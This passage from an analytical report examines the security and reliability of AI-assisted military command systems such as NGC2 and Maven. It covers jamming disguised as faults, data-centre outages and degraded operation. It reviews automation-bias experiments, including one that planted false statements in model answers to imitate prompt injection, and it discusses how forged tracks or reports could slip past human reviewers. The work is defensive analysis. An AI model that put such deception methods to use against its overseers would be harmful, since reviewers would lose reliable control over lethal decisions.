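Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said it had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform, which may be true, but the memo was about the combined system and the applications it hosted. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the memo was part of a process for sorting and reducing vulnerabilities, and Collins (2025) reported that the Army had resolved the risks. The memo could have been right when Chiulli wrote it even if all these statements are true.

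### After the 2026 exercises

In the U.S. Army's *Next Generation Command and Control* (2025), a transcript of a November press briefing, programme head Joseph Welch said security approval for new software took days instead of nearly a year. Faster approval gets repairs to soldiers sooner but leaves less time to find hidden flaws.

By August 2026 NGC2 combined more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). Welch said that every application went through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before soldiers used it. In one recent test, monitoring software detected unusual behaviour from an application and automatically isolated it while investigators checked whether somebody had compromised it. This is an improvement on a system that kept no record of its users' actions. But isolation deprives users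 of the application, and an outsider who could make uncompromised software look suspicious could trick the Army into switching it off.

In July about 10,000 soldiers of the 4th Infantry Division took NGC2 into the Mojave Desert for a ten-day exercise. Hardware overheated, and soldiers cooled some antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. Connections failed fairly often, and some applications did not show all the data that soldiers needed. The division's commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, told reporters that NGC2 was "ready, but not done", according to DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026). In the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026), he called it "functional but not optimized".

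The Army decided to expand it anyway. In October, Anduril won a five-year contract for as much as $1.8 billion, starting with I Corps in the Pacific, where units may be thousands of miles apart (Lawrence, 2026, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*). Nine companies shared another $93.6 million for applications (Ceder, 2026, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*).

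Officials have described their security checks in more detail than the results. Teams of Army hackers attacked the network in May 2026. Data on how many got in and how long they went unnoticed would be better evidence than the memo or the replies to it.

### Jamming that looks like a fault

Those attacks were part of Ivy Mass, an exercise in Colorado with 11 cyber teams and a dozen high-powered jammers. Breaking Defense's *Inside the Army's efforts to jam its own forces* followed the attacking side. The jammers actually disrupted the division's equipment, whereas in many exercises an umpire announces that a radio has stopped working. But domestic rules protect satellite navigation from real jamming, so other devices imitated the effect.

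The attackers did especially well when they jammed the network only partly. Soldiers turned on the equipment that senses interference if they knew they were being jammed, but when the network merely worked badly, they took the problem for an ordinary fault and spent their time on repairs. Lieutenant Colonel John Brasher, who commanded the attackers, said partial jamming was more useful than shutting the network down, because a brigade that is sure it is being jammed will find a way around it.

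A third actor could use the same method to keep a forged report from being corrected. For example, it could send a headquarters a false report of an attack, then use weak interference to slow the link to the unit that could deny it. The staff would blame the delay on the radio, and the false report would go uncorrected in the meantime.

The obvious remedy is to look for jamming as soon as performance drops, without first ruling out a fault. The Army is developing software for NGC2 that recognises the pattern of interference. Ellis also recommended moving to different ground. This helps identify the cause, because performance should recover if hills block the jamming signal, but not if the radio is broken. Either method can miss jamming. One electronic-warfare specialist said that the portable detector had trouble at certain frequencies, so a search that finds no jamming doesn't prove there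 is none.

### Suppliers and shared computing

A headquarters can also lose service because of damage hundreds of miles away. Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud-computing business, divides each region into several "availability zones", separate groups of data centres that are meant to fail independently. If three zones each had an independent 1 per cent chance of being destroyed in a given year, the chance of losing all three that year would be one in a million. Independence is a reasonable assumption for fires and burst pipes, but not for attacks, because an enemy who knows where the data centres are can target all three zones.

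Six months after the Iranian strikes on Gulf data centres in 2026, AWS said it could not restore data held only in one of its three zones in the United Arab Emirates, according to Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. A headquarters that kept its only copy of a target list there would have lost it permanently. In Bahrain, the strikes damaged several zones and in effect took the whole region offline. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* concludes that zones offer limited protection when an attack hits several sites in one region.

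The Pentagon plans to spread its computing over three tiers. Stanley described national centres of 100 megawatts or more, regional centres of at least 10, and portable units of up to 1 megawatt that can analyse drone video with no outside connection. The portable units would matter most in an outage, but each would have at most a hundredth of a national centre's power, so officers should expect smaller models or slower answers.

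Shared software creates a similar dependence. According to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026), the Army chose a single data layer for NGC2 in June 2026, led by Anduril with Palantir and a smaller firm, Raft. Anduril argues that a common layer lets the Army add new systems without rebuilding everything underneath, and that no single company should control every element. A common layer makes the applications easier to replace, but they all rely on it, so one bad update could affect several divisions at once.

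Suppose an intruder enters a supplier's office network and copies a list of customers' contact details, but can't reach the supplier's models or source code. The intruder can't alter a model or cut off a customer, but the list is still dangerous for a military customer. A forger who knows which officer deals with which engineer can write a convincing message about an urgent update.

### What an outage seems to mean

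The soldiers at Ivy Mass mistook an attack for a fault. The opposite mistake is more dangerous in a nuclear crisis. A state planning a first strike would want to blind its enemy's warning sensors and cut its communications beforehand, so a commander who loses them could mistake a failed update or a third party's intrusion for the start of a war. An outage can also be harder to investigate than a false alarm, because it may disable the sensors and links that staff would use to check it.

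Cimbala and Lowther, in *Nuclear Crisis Management for the Information Age*, argue that leaders who distrust their information, or their control over their own forces, may be less patient than leaders were in Cold War crises. If they expect to lose the command system soon, they have a reason to strike while it still works. The argument is based on reasoning about incentives, not on an observed case, and it is much weaker for a state whose submarines would survive a first strike. But even a small outage that does not harm the nuclear forces can give leaders a reason to strike early if they fear a larger one will follow.

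American nuclear command has to satisfy what Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, calls the "always/never rule": the weapons must always work when the President orders their use, and nobody must ever be able to use them without that order. A blackout brings these requirements into conflict. Officials who fear that an order won't get through have a reason to give more people the authority to launch, which makes unauthorised use more likely.

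Shared systems make these risks worse. If a third actor jams a satellite that also carries nuclear warnings, the nuclear command may raise its alert level as a precaution. The rival then sees the higher alert level without knowing about the jamming. Hays writes that the modernised nuclear system must fit in with the Pentagon's joint command network, and that the move from analogue to digital equipment creates new weaknesses in cyberspace and the radio spectrum.

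Separate links for nuclear warnings and orders would help, though they cost more and an outsider can attack them too. If nuclear and conventional systems still share some links, warning officers need to know exactly which ones, so that they can predict what they will lose when a conventional network fails. They will then find the outage less alarming than one they can't explain.

### Working without part of the system

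Degraded operation is a planned, more limited way of working for when part of the system has failed or the staff no longer trust it. Suppose the division by the river loses its satellite link at 2:10 a.m., two days before the exercise.

The staff first have to notice that something is wrong. Each computer on the network can send a short signed message every few seconds, so that missing messages set off an alarm within a minute. The software should also raise an alarm when messages arrive late, since partial jamming may only delay them. Because the alarm can't identify the cause, one team looks for a fault while others look for jamming and intrusion.

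When a data feed stops, screens have to show which data are out of date. NGC2 tablets display friendly forces in real time, so without the feed a moving unit may look parked. After 15 minutes, a vehicle that can travel at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 10 kilometres of its last known position, an area of about 314 square kilometres. After half an hour the area is four times as large. The map should therefore show when each vehicle was last observed, and draw a circle that grows until a new report arrives. Software that recommends strikes should drop any moving target whose circle has become too large.

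Next the division switches to local computers and other communications. Planners list the communication methods in advance as primary, alternate, contingency and emergency, an arrangement known as PACE. L3Harris, a radio maker, says in *A Collaborative Capstone* (2026) that its equipment supports PACE. NGC2 can use satellites, private 5G and ground radio links. If all four methods depend on the same power supply or login server, a single failure could disable them all. A stronger radio signal may get through but may also reveal where the headquarters is, so Ellis wants commanders to decide how much to transmit.

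Local computing only helps if the necessary software is already installed locally. In an exercise in November 2025, the division sent drone video to the cloud, and the people running the AI models downloaded it from there. Losing the cloud link would have stopped target recognition even though the drone and its camera still worked. GAO found that the Army intends NGC2 to run with or without the cloud. If the local model is smaller or older than the usual one, the screen should show this, because the local model will make different mistakes.

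Preserving authority depends more on orders than on equipment. Before contact is lost, the division's commander needs written instructions on what to do without further approval, what to leave alone, who takes over if the commander also cannot be reached, and when these powers expire. A lost link must not give anyone more authority to use force than those instructions allow. Software must never treat silence from a higher headquarters as consent. When a message arrives over an emergency radio, the staff have to authenticate it, because an outsider who caused the outage may also have forged the first message after it.

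Everyone's eagerness to return to normal after an outage creates a risk. If an intruder caused the outage, reconnecting at once could let the intruder back in or spread altered records. The staff should compare the software with signed copies, restore data from before the intrusion, and reconnect a small part of the network first. They need logs to know how far back to go, which is another reason Chiulli's finding was serious. They also need to reconcile the records that the division and its higher headquarters updated separately during the outage. Orders that waited in a queue need fresh confirmation, because an order to fire that was correct when it was issued may be disastrous a few hours later.

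### Neither stopping nor carrying on is always safe

Engineers often design machines, such as lifts, to stop when something fails. Stopping suits a planned strike on a building, because the building will still be there tomorrow and a mistaken strike can't be undone. But if a system defending a camp against incoming drones stops, the drones get through. If it keeps operating on outdated information about what is in the air, it may shoot down a friendly aircraft or an airliner.

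The default therefore has to depend on the task, how quickly inaction would cause harm, and whether anyone could reverse a mistake. Air defence might keep firing at approaching objects that its own radar detects, but stop firing at anything reported only over the network. Casualty evacuation should continue, coordinated by voice radio. A change of nuclear alert status should wait for authenticated confirmation if the forces can survive the delay.

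An outsider can exploit a command system that responds to every outage in the same way. Anyone with a jammer can halt operations if every outage stops them. If the last orders stay in force instead, an intruder can plant a false target and then cut the link before the correction arrives. Varying the response by task reduces both dangers, but it gives staff more rules to remember when they are tired.

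### Exercises without the AI

Staff can find out whether they could cope without the system only by practising. The attack on Iran averaged about 340 targets a day with Maven's help. Suppose, as an invented figure, that the same staffs could properly check only 60 a day by hand. They would have to leave out more than four in five. An exercise should measure how many targets staff can actually check by hand, how accurately they do it, and whether commanders reduce their plans to match or approve the rest with less checking. Exercises should begin without warning, and sometimes with a slow network instead of a complete outage. Some should include a blackout with a harmless cause, in which the right response is to wait. All exercises should continue through the system's recovery.

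The Army has done part of this. Ivy Mass included real jamming. In the July exercise, some soldiers kept whiteboard maps as a backup, though Axios attributed this to their still learning the tablets, not to a planned test. According to GAO, the Army evaluated a test in early 2026 and found the communications resilient, but acknowledged that they had not been fully stressed. It left testing of the data layer and the cloud on a degraded network for later. *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits* (Borgeson, 2026) reports that in July the simulation team mainly supplied extra message traffic and was still working on a fuller model of network disruption.

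GAO described a 30-month plan to replace some of the older communications and computing systems, and in September III Armored Corps became the first unit to give up an older network for NGC2 in a single changeover. The older systems are slow, but they may not share NGC2's flaws. A unit should show that it can fight for several days with NGC2 switched off before it hands them in.

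## Why human approval may not stop a planted error

Armed forces usually answer worries that software could be misled by saying that a person makes the decision. According to the legal journal JUSTICE, a basic principle of the Israeli army is that only a commander can make the final decision to use force. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) quotes Colonel John Ohlund, who leads US Air Force experiments with AI planning tools, as saying that the tools save time "while still allowing humans to make the final decisions". Maven and Agent Network come with the same assurance.

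Requiring human approval establishes who has authority, but not whether the approver could tell a planted error from a sound proposal. To stop a planted error, the approver needs time to check the proposal, the competence to judge it, the freedom to refuse it, and information that hasn't passed through the same software.

### What a reviewer needs

In the Air Force's DASH 2 experiment in 2025, software took about eight seconds to propose ways of matching weapons to targets, while human teams took 16 minutes, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. People who work out a plan themselves have to look up the target, the weapon and the weather, and may notice that something doesn't fit. An officer who receives a finished plan has to check those details separately, with other plans waiting. War adds to the pressure, because after about two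 weeks of fighting a force gets through its prepared target list and starts demanding new targets, a former senior military official told Defense One (2026).

Some errors are easy to catch with the right information. Major General Robert Claude told The War Zone that the software had proposed infrared-guided weapons without accounting for cloud. Anyone with a weather report could correct that mistake. A fake launcher is harder to catch, because the reviewer needs evidence about that location from a source the forger hasn't tampered with. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that people check less when a system merges several steps of analysis into one recommendation. An officer who opens the supporting reports may see only those the software selected.

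People lose competence when software does their work, and some reviewers lack it from the start. In the follow-up experiment, DASH 3, the best tool produced workable plans 97 per cent of the time and people 48 per cent. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) explains why the comparison favoured the software. The problems were deliberately unfamiliar, one participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare, and the winning company had reformatted the briefing data for its tool. Still, a reviewer whose own plans fail about half the time will usually be wrong to overrule such a tool. The reviewer therefore learns to accept its proposals, and will tend to approve the errors it makes if somebody corrupts its data.

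An officer with the formal power to refuse a strike may still feel pressure to approve it. If the officer refuses and the launcher is false, proof of that may never arrive, but if the launcher is real, it may fire. The problem is worse for decisions about going to war. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) point out in *Integrators at War* that nobody can show afterwards that an AI's advice was wrong, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

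### Experiments with aircraft and targets

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Algorithm aversion is the opposite, a reluctance to take good advice because it comes from a machine. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on either in a military setting, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from partly hidden pictures whether an aircraft was their own country's or an enemy's. They then received a suggestion, right or wrong at random, that was described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

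Participants changed 23 per cent of their answers. When the suggestion came from the AI, describing it as extensively tested raised the rate by about 1.7 percentage points, and harder pictures raised it by 3.5. People who knew least about AI switched about 20 per cent of the time, those with a moderate background 25 per cent, and those who knew most 16 per cent, so a little knowledge seems to make people more willing to follow the AI. But switching was often right, and the average participant had correctly identified only 2.65 of five practice aircraft, barely better than guessing. The study is therefore better evidence of who relies on advice than of how often a forgery would mislead a competent officer.

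For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier sample. On the easier pictures, where participants could see enough to check the AI's advice, cadets followed wrong advice 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent, after adjustment for other differences between the groups. Training may explain the gap, but the researchers don't claim to have proved it, and the civilians had taken the test three years earlier.

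The risk from a planted error depends mostly on how often wrong advice leads people to abandon a correct answer. In the paper, cadets followed wrong advice 20 times in 516 trials. If about half of those trials had wrong advice, and cadets began with the right answer as often as they did during practice (77 per cent), then a rough estimate is that wrong advice changed a correct answer about one time in ten. The same calculation for the civilians gives about one in three. The civilian figure is close to the results of *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), in which wrong AI suggestions misled 32.3 per cent of people who had used AI before and 40.2 per cent of those who hadn't.

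Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make aversion to AI advice by far the bigger problem. This figure is probably too high. The number of trials used to calculate it matches the total for all the easier rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include people who already had the right answer and had no reason to switch.

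Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, although it was no more accurate. It is sensible to trust a well-tested system more, but this also makes people more likely to trust forged information that enters it. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software of varying accuracy. A single planted error in a very accurate system is therefore about the hardest kind for a human reviewer to catch.

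### When people resisted the machine

Other experiments found little sign of blind trust in AI. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) used a replica of a real targeting aid in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Its abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of aversion to AI, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes what appears to be the same work. It reports that participants approved more strikes when human intelligence officers had supplied the information than when AI had, but the gap disappeared when participants received more detail.

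This is good evidence against the idea that soldiers approve whatever a computer proposes. Kahn and colleagues say the best-known report of this, that Israeli operators had only seconds to approve targets from Lavender, was likely incorrect. But soldiers who approve fewer of the machine's proposals don't necessarily spot the false ones. The effect of added detail is also worrying, because a forger can supply convincing detail.

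In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed short films to 81 Australian trainee officers, who had to decide whether to shoot the person who appeared. Some films had labels like those an AI would add, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to their decisions. The trainees seem to have relied on what they saw rather than on the labels, but the researchers had warned them that the labels could be wrong, and a sample of 81 could easily miss a modest effect.

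*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite. Participants had to tell enemies from civilians in uncertain images, and reversed their judgements when a robot randomly disagreed with them. The results may differ because of what people could see for themselves. A trainee watching a man raise a rifle has evidence that a label can't easily outweigh, but an officer reading a target list usually has no such evidence.

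The West Point test also covered only errors of commission, in which a person follows bad advice, and couldn't measure errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the software gave no alert. If a planted instruction makes an agent leave out a warning, the officer has no proposal to reject.

### Advice in fluent prose

Most evidence on language models comes from civilians. In *From Hype to Reality*, Lynch and Niss followed one American airman's use of language models over three months. They call the models' value to military personnel an open question.

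The civilian study *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found this effect even when the advice was wrong and accuracy was rewarded. In a headquarters, "I don't know" is often the right response to a forged report. But an officer given a fluent paragraph about a rival's intentions may agree with it when they should admit uncertainty and wait.

*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) comes closest to testing a planted error. The researchers put plausible false statements into a model's answers, partly to imitate prompt injection, and measured how much of the false material ended up in people's finished work. The study had 77 participants, according to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026). They could also use a search engine, which gave them more access to independent information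 than many officers on a closed network would have.

### The Patriot crews and Stanislav Petrov

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid. The established practice of favouring the automatic settings made the problem worse.

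The British inquiry into the Tornado found that the crew's computer had classified the aircraft, which was returning to base in Kuwait, as a missile that homes in on radars. The crew sent an electronic query asking whether it was friendly and got no answer, probably because the Tornado's identification equipment had failed. They had about a minute to decide. Their communications equipment was still in transit, so they lacked the wider picture of air traffic that other units could have given them, and their training had focused more on recognising threats than false alarms. Besides the computer's classification, they had only the missing reply, which seemed to confirm it even though a friendly aircraft with broken equipment would not have replied either.

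Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty in a bunker near Moscow on 26 September 1983 when the computer reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The warning satellites had registered sunlight on high clouds as missile exhaust.

Petrov had much more to go on than the Patriot crew. By his later account, he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles. He was an engineer who knew that the satellite system was new and had faults. Staff watching the satellite pictures saw no launch. Ground radars also showed nothing, though missiles would have been out of their range for the first several minutes. Despite all this, he later put the odds that the alarm was real at about 50-50.

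Petrov and the Patriot crew were in different situations, so it would be unfair to call him wise and them careless. Petrov had to decide what to report, and others would have decided whether to launch. The Patriot crew thought a missile was about to hit them. Overruling the machine can also kill people. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues say that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew rejected the identification.

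Neither the Patriot shootdowns nor Petrov's false alarm involved a third party, so they are of limited use for understanding deception. Petrov's best reason for doubting the alarm, which came from a malfunction, was that an attack with only five missiles made no sense. A forger who knew he would reason this way would have shown him hundreds.

### How many reviewers a real check takes

A headquarters can work out in advance whether its reviewers have enough time. Suppose that each reviewer can spend 45 minutes of every hour on checks, with the rest going on breaks, messages and handovers. Then:

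reviewers needed = (proposals per hour × minutes per check) / 45

The figures in the table are illustrative, though 14 proposals an hour is roughly the pace of the American strikes on Iran.

| Proposals per hour | Minutes per check | Reviewers needed at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 12 | 4 |
| 14 | 120 | 38 |
| 60 | 3 | 4 |
| 60 | 12 | 16 |
| 6,000 | 12 | 1,600 |

At the pace of the Iran strikes, 12-minute checks would take only four reviewers at a time, or 12 over three shifts. But 12 minutes is only long enough to read the record and look at existing images. If the record is out of date, as it reportedly was at Minab, the reviewer may approve the target anyway. If a real check takes two hours, because the reviewer must obtain and study fresh evidence, the number rises to 38 at a time, or 114 over three shifts. Kahn and colleagues note that with 20 people, an American corps using Maven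 matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. An army could therefore reassign 114 people to checking and still save most of the labour.

The two rows with 60 proposals show how a shortage of reviewers can go unnoticed. A headquarters with four reviewers instead of 16 still gets through its queue, but each proposal gets three minutes of review instead of 12. In both cases, the records show a human approval for every strike. An outsider could also create the shortage by planting tracks. Sixty planted tracks would take up 16 hours of reviewers' time, even if the reviewers caught every one.

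The last row comes from DASH 2. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Nobody would try to review all of them. If the software presents only its best solution to each problem, six reviewers are enough, but nobody checks its choice among some 300 alternatives for each problem.

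### Requirements for the screen

The screen should show where each claim came from, when the last observation was made, and which reports disagree. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people relied less on a model's wrong answers when its sources gave them useful information. But *From Text to Trust* (2025) suggests that showing a model's whole analysis at once can overload people without improving their judgement of it. For a suspected launcher, the strongest contrary report and the date of the latest picture would probably help more than a page of supporting arguments.

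Reviewers also need a way to check the evidence without relying on the software that made the recommendation, such as the original video or a direct line to the unit that reported the launcher. The Australian experiment and Petrov's case support this, though only indirectly.

The software should ask for the officer's own judgement before it reveals the AI's, because otherwise the officer may look only for reasons to agree. Horowitz and Kahn's experiment and the West Point study both used this order, but neither compared it with showing the advice first, so they don't prove that it helps. Some people in them still abandoned correct answers, so the order isn't enough by itself. Asking first also takes time, so a busy headquarters might require it for every proposal that could kill civilians or cross a border, and for a random sample of the rest. "Not enough evidence" should be as easy to select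 as "approve" or "reject".

Limiting how many approvals a reviewer can give per hour would keep a long queue from rushing the checks. If a proper check takes 12 minutes, the software should accept no more than about four approvals an hour from one reviewer and hold the rest. This proposal is based on arithmetic, not experiments. An officer could still wait out the time without checking anything. The limit suits planned strikes best, because defence against incoming missiles can't wait for it.

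### Requirements for staff

Reviewers who almost never see a forgery will be poor at spotting one, so their commanders should plant test forgeries among the real proposals. Airport security already uses software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. A reviewer who checks four proposals an hour handles 32 in an eight-hour shift, so if one in 50 is a test, the reviewer sees about two tests every three shifts. The headquarters also learns what share of the tests its reviewers catch, which is much better evidence of effective human control than a count of approvals. If a reviewer approves a test, the software has to withdraw it before it can become an order. None of the military experiments described here tried this method, and it trains people only against tricks that the trainers have thought of.

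CSET recommends examinations for operators involved in lethal operations and regular certification of whole units. The cadets' results give some support to training, as does the finding that wrong suggestions misled a smaller share of experienced AI users. The examinations should include work without the AI, because a reviewer who can't assess a target alone can't tell when the software is wrong. In March 2026, Defense One found little evidence that the Pentagon was taking steps to keep its AI users mentally sharp, or even monitoring how AI affected them.

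Rosen and Anderson-Samways want a named person to be accountable for each engagement in which AI generates targets or recommends lethal force. That is reasonable only if the person can also stop the queue of targets, because otherwise they would be blamed for errors they had no power to prevent. Refusing a target should take no more paperwork than approving one, and commanders should not judge reviewers by how many targets they approve. CSET proposes that each unit have an officer who collects reports of AI incidents, and refusals could go to the same officer. An unexplained run of refusals might be the first sign that somebody has tampered with a source.

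These protections rest mostly on common sense, but what happened to Petrov shows why they are needed. His superiors reprimanded him for not keeping the logbook properly during the alarm.

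## Deriving safety requirements by hazard analysis

A command system needs more than better screens and trained reviewers, and a headquarters can use hazard analysis to find the other requirements. Engineers start with the losses they want to prevent, identify the hazards that could lead to them, and derive safety constraints from those hazards. The constraints have to be specific enough to test. "The AI must give good advice" is too vague, but Müller and colleagues observe that people who want AI for decisions about going to war often can't say much more than that about what it should do.

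### Severity and probability

The US armed forces analyse hazards under a standard called MIL-STD-882. The current edition is the Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), which amends a text from 2012. In a 2024 presentation, *MIL-STD-882E*, the Pentagon officials DeLuca and Vega said the change was part of a plan to reduce harm to civilians. They also said that a technical group had found 62 gaps in the standard, and that the Pentagon was considering whether to revise it again, cancel it or adopt a standard from outside government.

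Under the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), engineers rate each hazard by the severity and probability of the harm it could cause. Severity runs from negligible to catastrophic, and probability runs from improbable (generally less than one in a million) to frequent. Eliminated hazards have their own probability level. A table converts the two ratings into a risk level. A catastrophic hazard is a high risk if it is frequent and a medium risk if it is improbable. Someone with the right authority must accept the remaining risk before the system goes into use. A representative of the users must also agree, but only if the risk is serious or high.

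The severity scale's top category, "catastrophic", is too broad for a command system. It covers any death and any damage of $10 million or more, so a fatal lorry accident and a nuclear war get the same rating. Programmes can ask for approval to use their own scale, and those that build warning software should do so.

The standard's ranking of remedies is more useful. Engineers should first try to eliminate the hazard, then reduce it by changing the design, then add safety features, then add warnings. Signs, procedures and training come last, and the standard advises against relying on them alone when the harm could be critical or catastrophic. Because an officer's approval of an AI's proposal is a procedure, a system that relies on it as the only safeguard against a wrongful strike falls short of the Pentagon's own guidance, however well the officer performs.

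### When somebody chooses the moment

Probability ratings suit parts that break at random. Suppose one of a warning system's two sensors has a 1 in 1,000 chance of falsely reporting a launch during its service life. The other sensor would contradict the report, but it is off for maintenance one hour in 2,000. If the two events are unrelated, the chance of a false report while the other sensor is off is 1 in 2 million, which counts as improbable.

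An outsider who learns the maintenance schedule will send a false report during that hour. The figures of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 then no longer matter, because the outsider produces the report and picks the hour. The engineers couldn't foresee this even from years of accurate fault records. They also can't solve the problem by estimating the chance of an attack, because that chance depends partly on what they do, and if they close one gap, the outsider will look for another.

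*An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Leveson, 2019) raises the broader objection that engineers can calculate the probability of a failure only if failures occur at random, and software and human failures don't. A programming mistake produces the same wrong result every time the same situation arises. The Department of Defense accepts this for software, and has engineers rate software by how much control it exercises instead of how likely it is to fail.

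Probabilities are still useful. The earlier false-alarm calculation showed how much a third actor could reduce the value of a warning at various success rates, even though nobody knows the true rate. But such an estimate is a poor reason to leave a hazard unaddressed.

### Software that only advises

The 2012 standard has five software control categories. Together with severity, the category determines how much work engineers must do to check the software. For a hazard that could be catastrophic, the requirements are:

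| Category | What the software does | Required work |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls dangerous equipment when nobody could detect a problem and step in | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, with in-depth safety testing |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls such equipment but leaves time for an independent safeguard, or displays information on which an operator must act at once | The same as category 1 |
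| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant | Issues commands that somebody else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | The same, without analysis of the code |
| 4. Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but the operator need not act to avoid harm | Analysis of requirements and architecture, with in-depth safety testing |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over dangerous equipment and supplies no safety information | None |

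Engineers could argue for putting an AI that warns of attacks in any of three categories. They could choose category 4 because the officer can avoid harm from a false warning by doing nothing, or category 2 because in a real attack the officer must act at once on what the screen shows. Category 3 requires several independent safeguards, and an officer who sees only what the software selected is not one. The strictest category that applies is the right one, because the same software can cause both kinds of harm. But a programme short of time has a reason to choose category 4, because nobody then has to analyse the design or the code.

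Even the strictest category would provide little assurance about the AI model itself, because nobody can read billions of parameters as they would read code. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that AI components lead to unknown performance in untested situations. Code analysis is more useful for the ordinary software around the model, which determines who receives a warning and whether two reports count as separate.

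Pentagon policy has a similar gap, since its main directive on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not cover decision-support systems. Rosen and Anderson-Samways say these systems lack scrutiny because people presume that they preserve human judgement if they don't use force themselves. They want the Pentagon to extend the directive to decision-support systems.

### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

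Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) partly to find accidents in which nothing breaks. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of Navy aircraft ferrying missiles. One pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and fired a dummy missile as a test. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software chose a missile in a better position, which was live. The software worked as designed and the pilot followed his instructions, so engineers who only asked which part might fail would not have found the danger.

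The people with a stake in the system first choose the losses that the analysis will address. The analysts then list the hazards that could lead to each loss. Leveson and Thomas recommend listing no more than about seven to ten hazards, each describing a state of the whole system. "Brake failure" is only one of many possible causes of a hazard, so analysts who start from it may miss the others.

Analysts first restate a hazard as a constraint that prevents it. If the hazard is two aircraft flying too close together, the constraint is that they must stay a minimum distance apart. Further constraints cover what must happen if the hazard occurs anyway. For example, someone must detect the problem in time to prevent a collision. A constraint should not name a particular device, because that could rule out a better solution.

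Next the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what, with commands running down and feedback running up. Each controller, which may be a person or a program, acts on a process model, its current picture of whatever it controls. The analysts don't assume that anybody obeys or that any report is true. Drawing the diagram can reveal a commander who lacks the information needed for a decision, or two controllers who can give conflicting orders.

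The analysts then take each control action in turn and ask how it could lead to a hazard. There are four possibilities: the controller doesn't give a necessary command, gives an unsafe one, gives a command at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops too soon. Finally, they work out causal scenarios, which explain why a controller might do one of these things or why a safe command might have no effect. Each scenario can lead to a more detailed constraint.

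### The same method for deliberate harm

Leveson argues that a false process model is equally dangerous whether an accident or an enemy caused it. Her example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. By her account, it made the control system register the centrifuges as spinning more slowly than they were, so the system kept speeding them up until they wore out. Similarly, a third party who plants evidence of an attack gives a commander a false process model.

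STPA for Security follows the same steps as STPA but includes deliberate causes in its scenarios. It starts from the losses to be prevented, whereas cybersecurity teams usually list threats and try to keep intruders out. The aim is a system in which an intruder who gets in can do no serious harm. Leveson says Air Force evaluations found this approach much more effective than the usual one, though she gives no figures in her essay. Colonel William Young of the US Air Force presented STPA for Security at a meeting where Air Force test units also reported on pilot programmes with STPA, according to Dayton Daily News' *AFIT hosts Cybersecurity and Safety Technical Interchange meeting*.

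A joint analysis can also find security measures that are themselves dangerous. Leveson and Thomas describe a car rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. The motion of a ferry triggered the device in the cars on board. They could not drive off, and the whole ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. The Army's automatic isolation of suspicious applications needs to be checked for similar hazards.

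### Inadvertent launch in US missile defence

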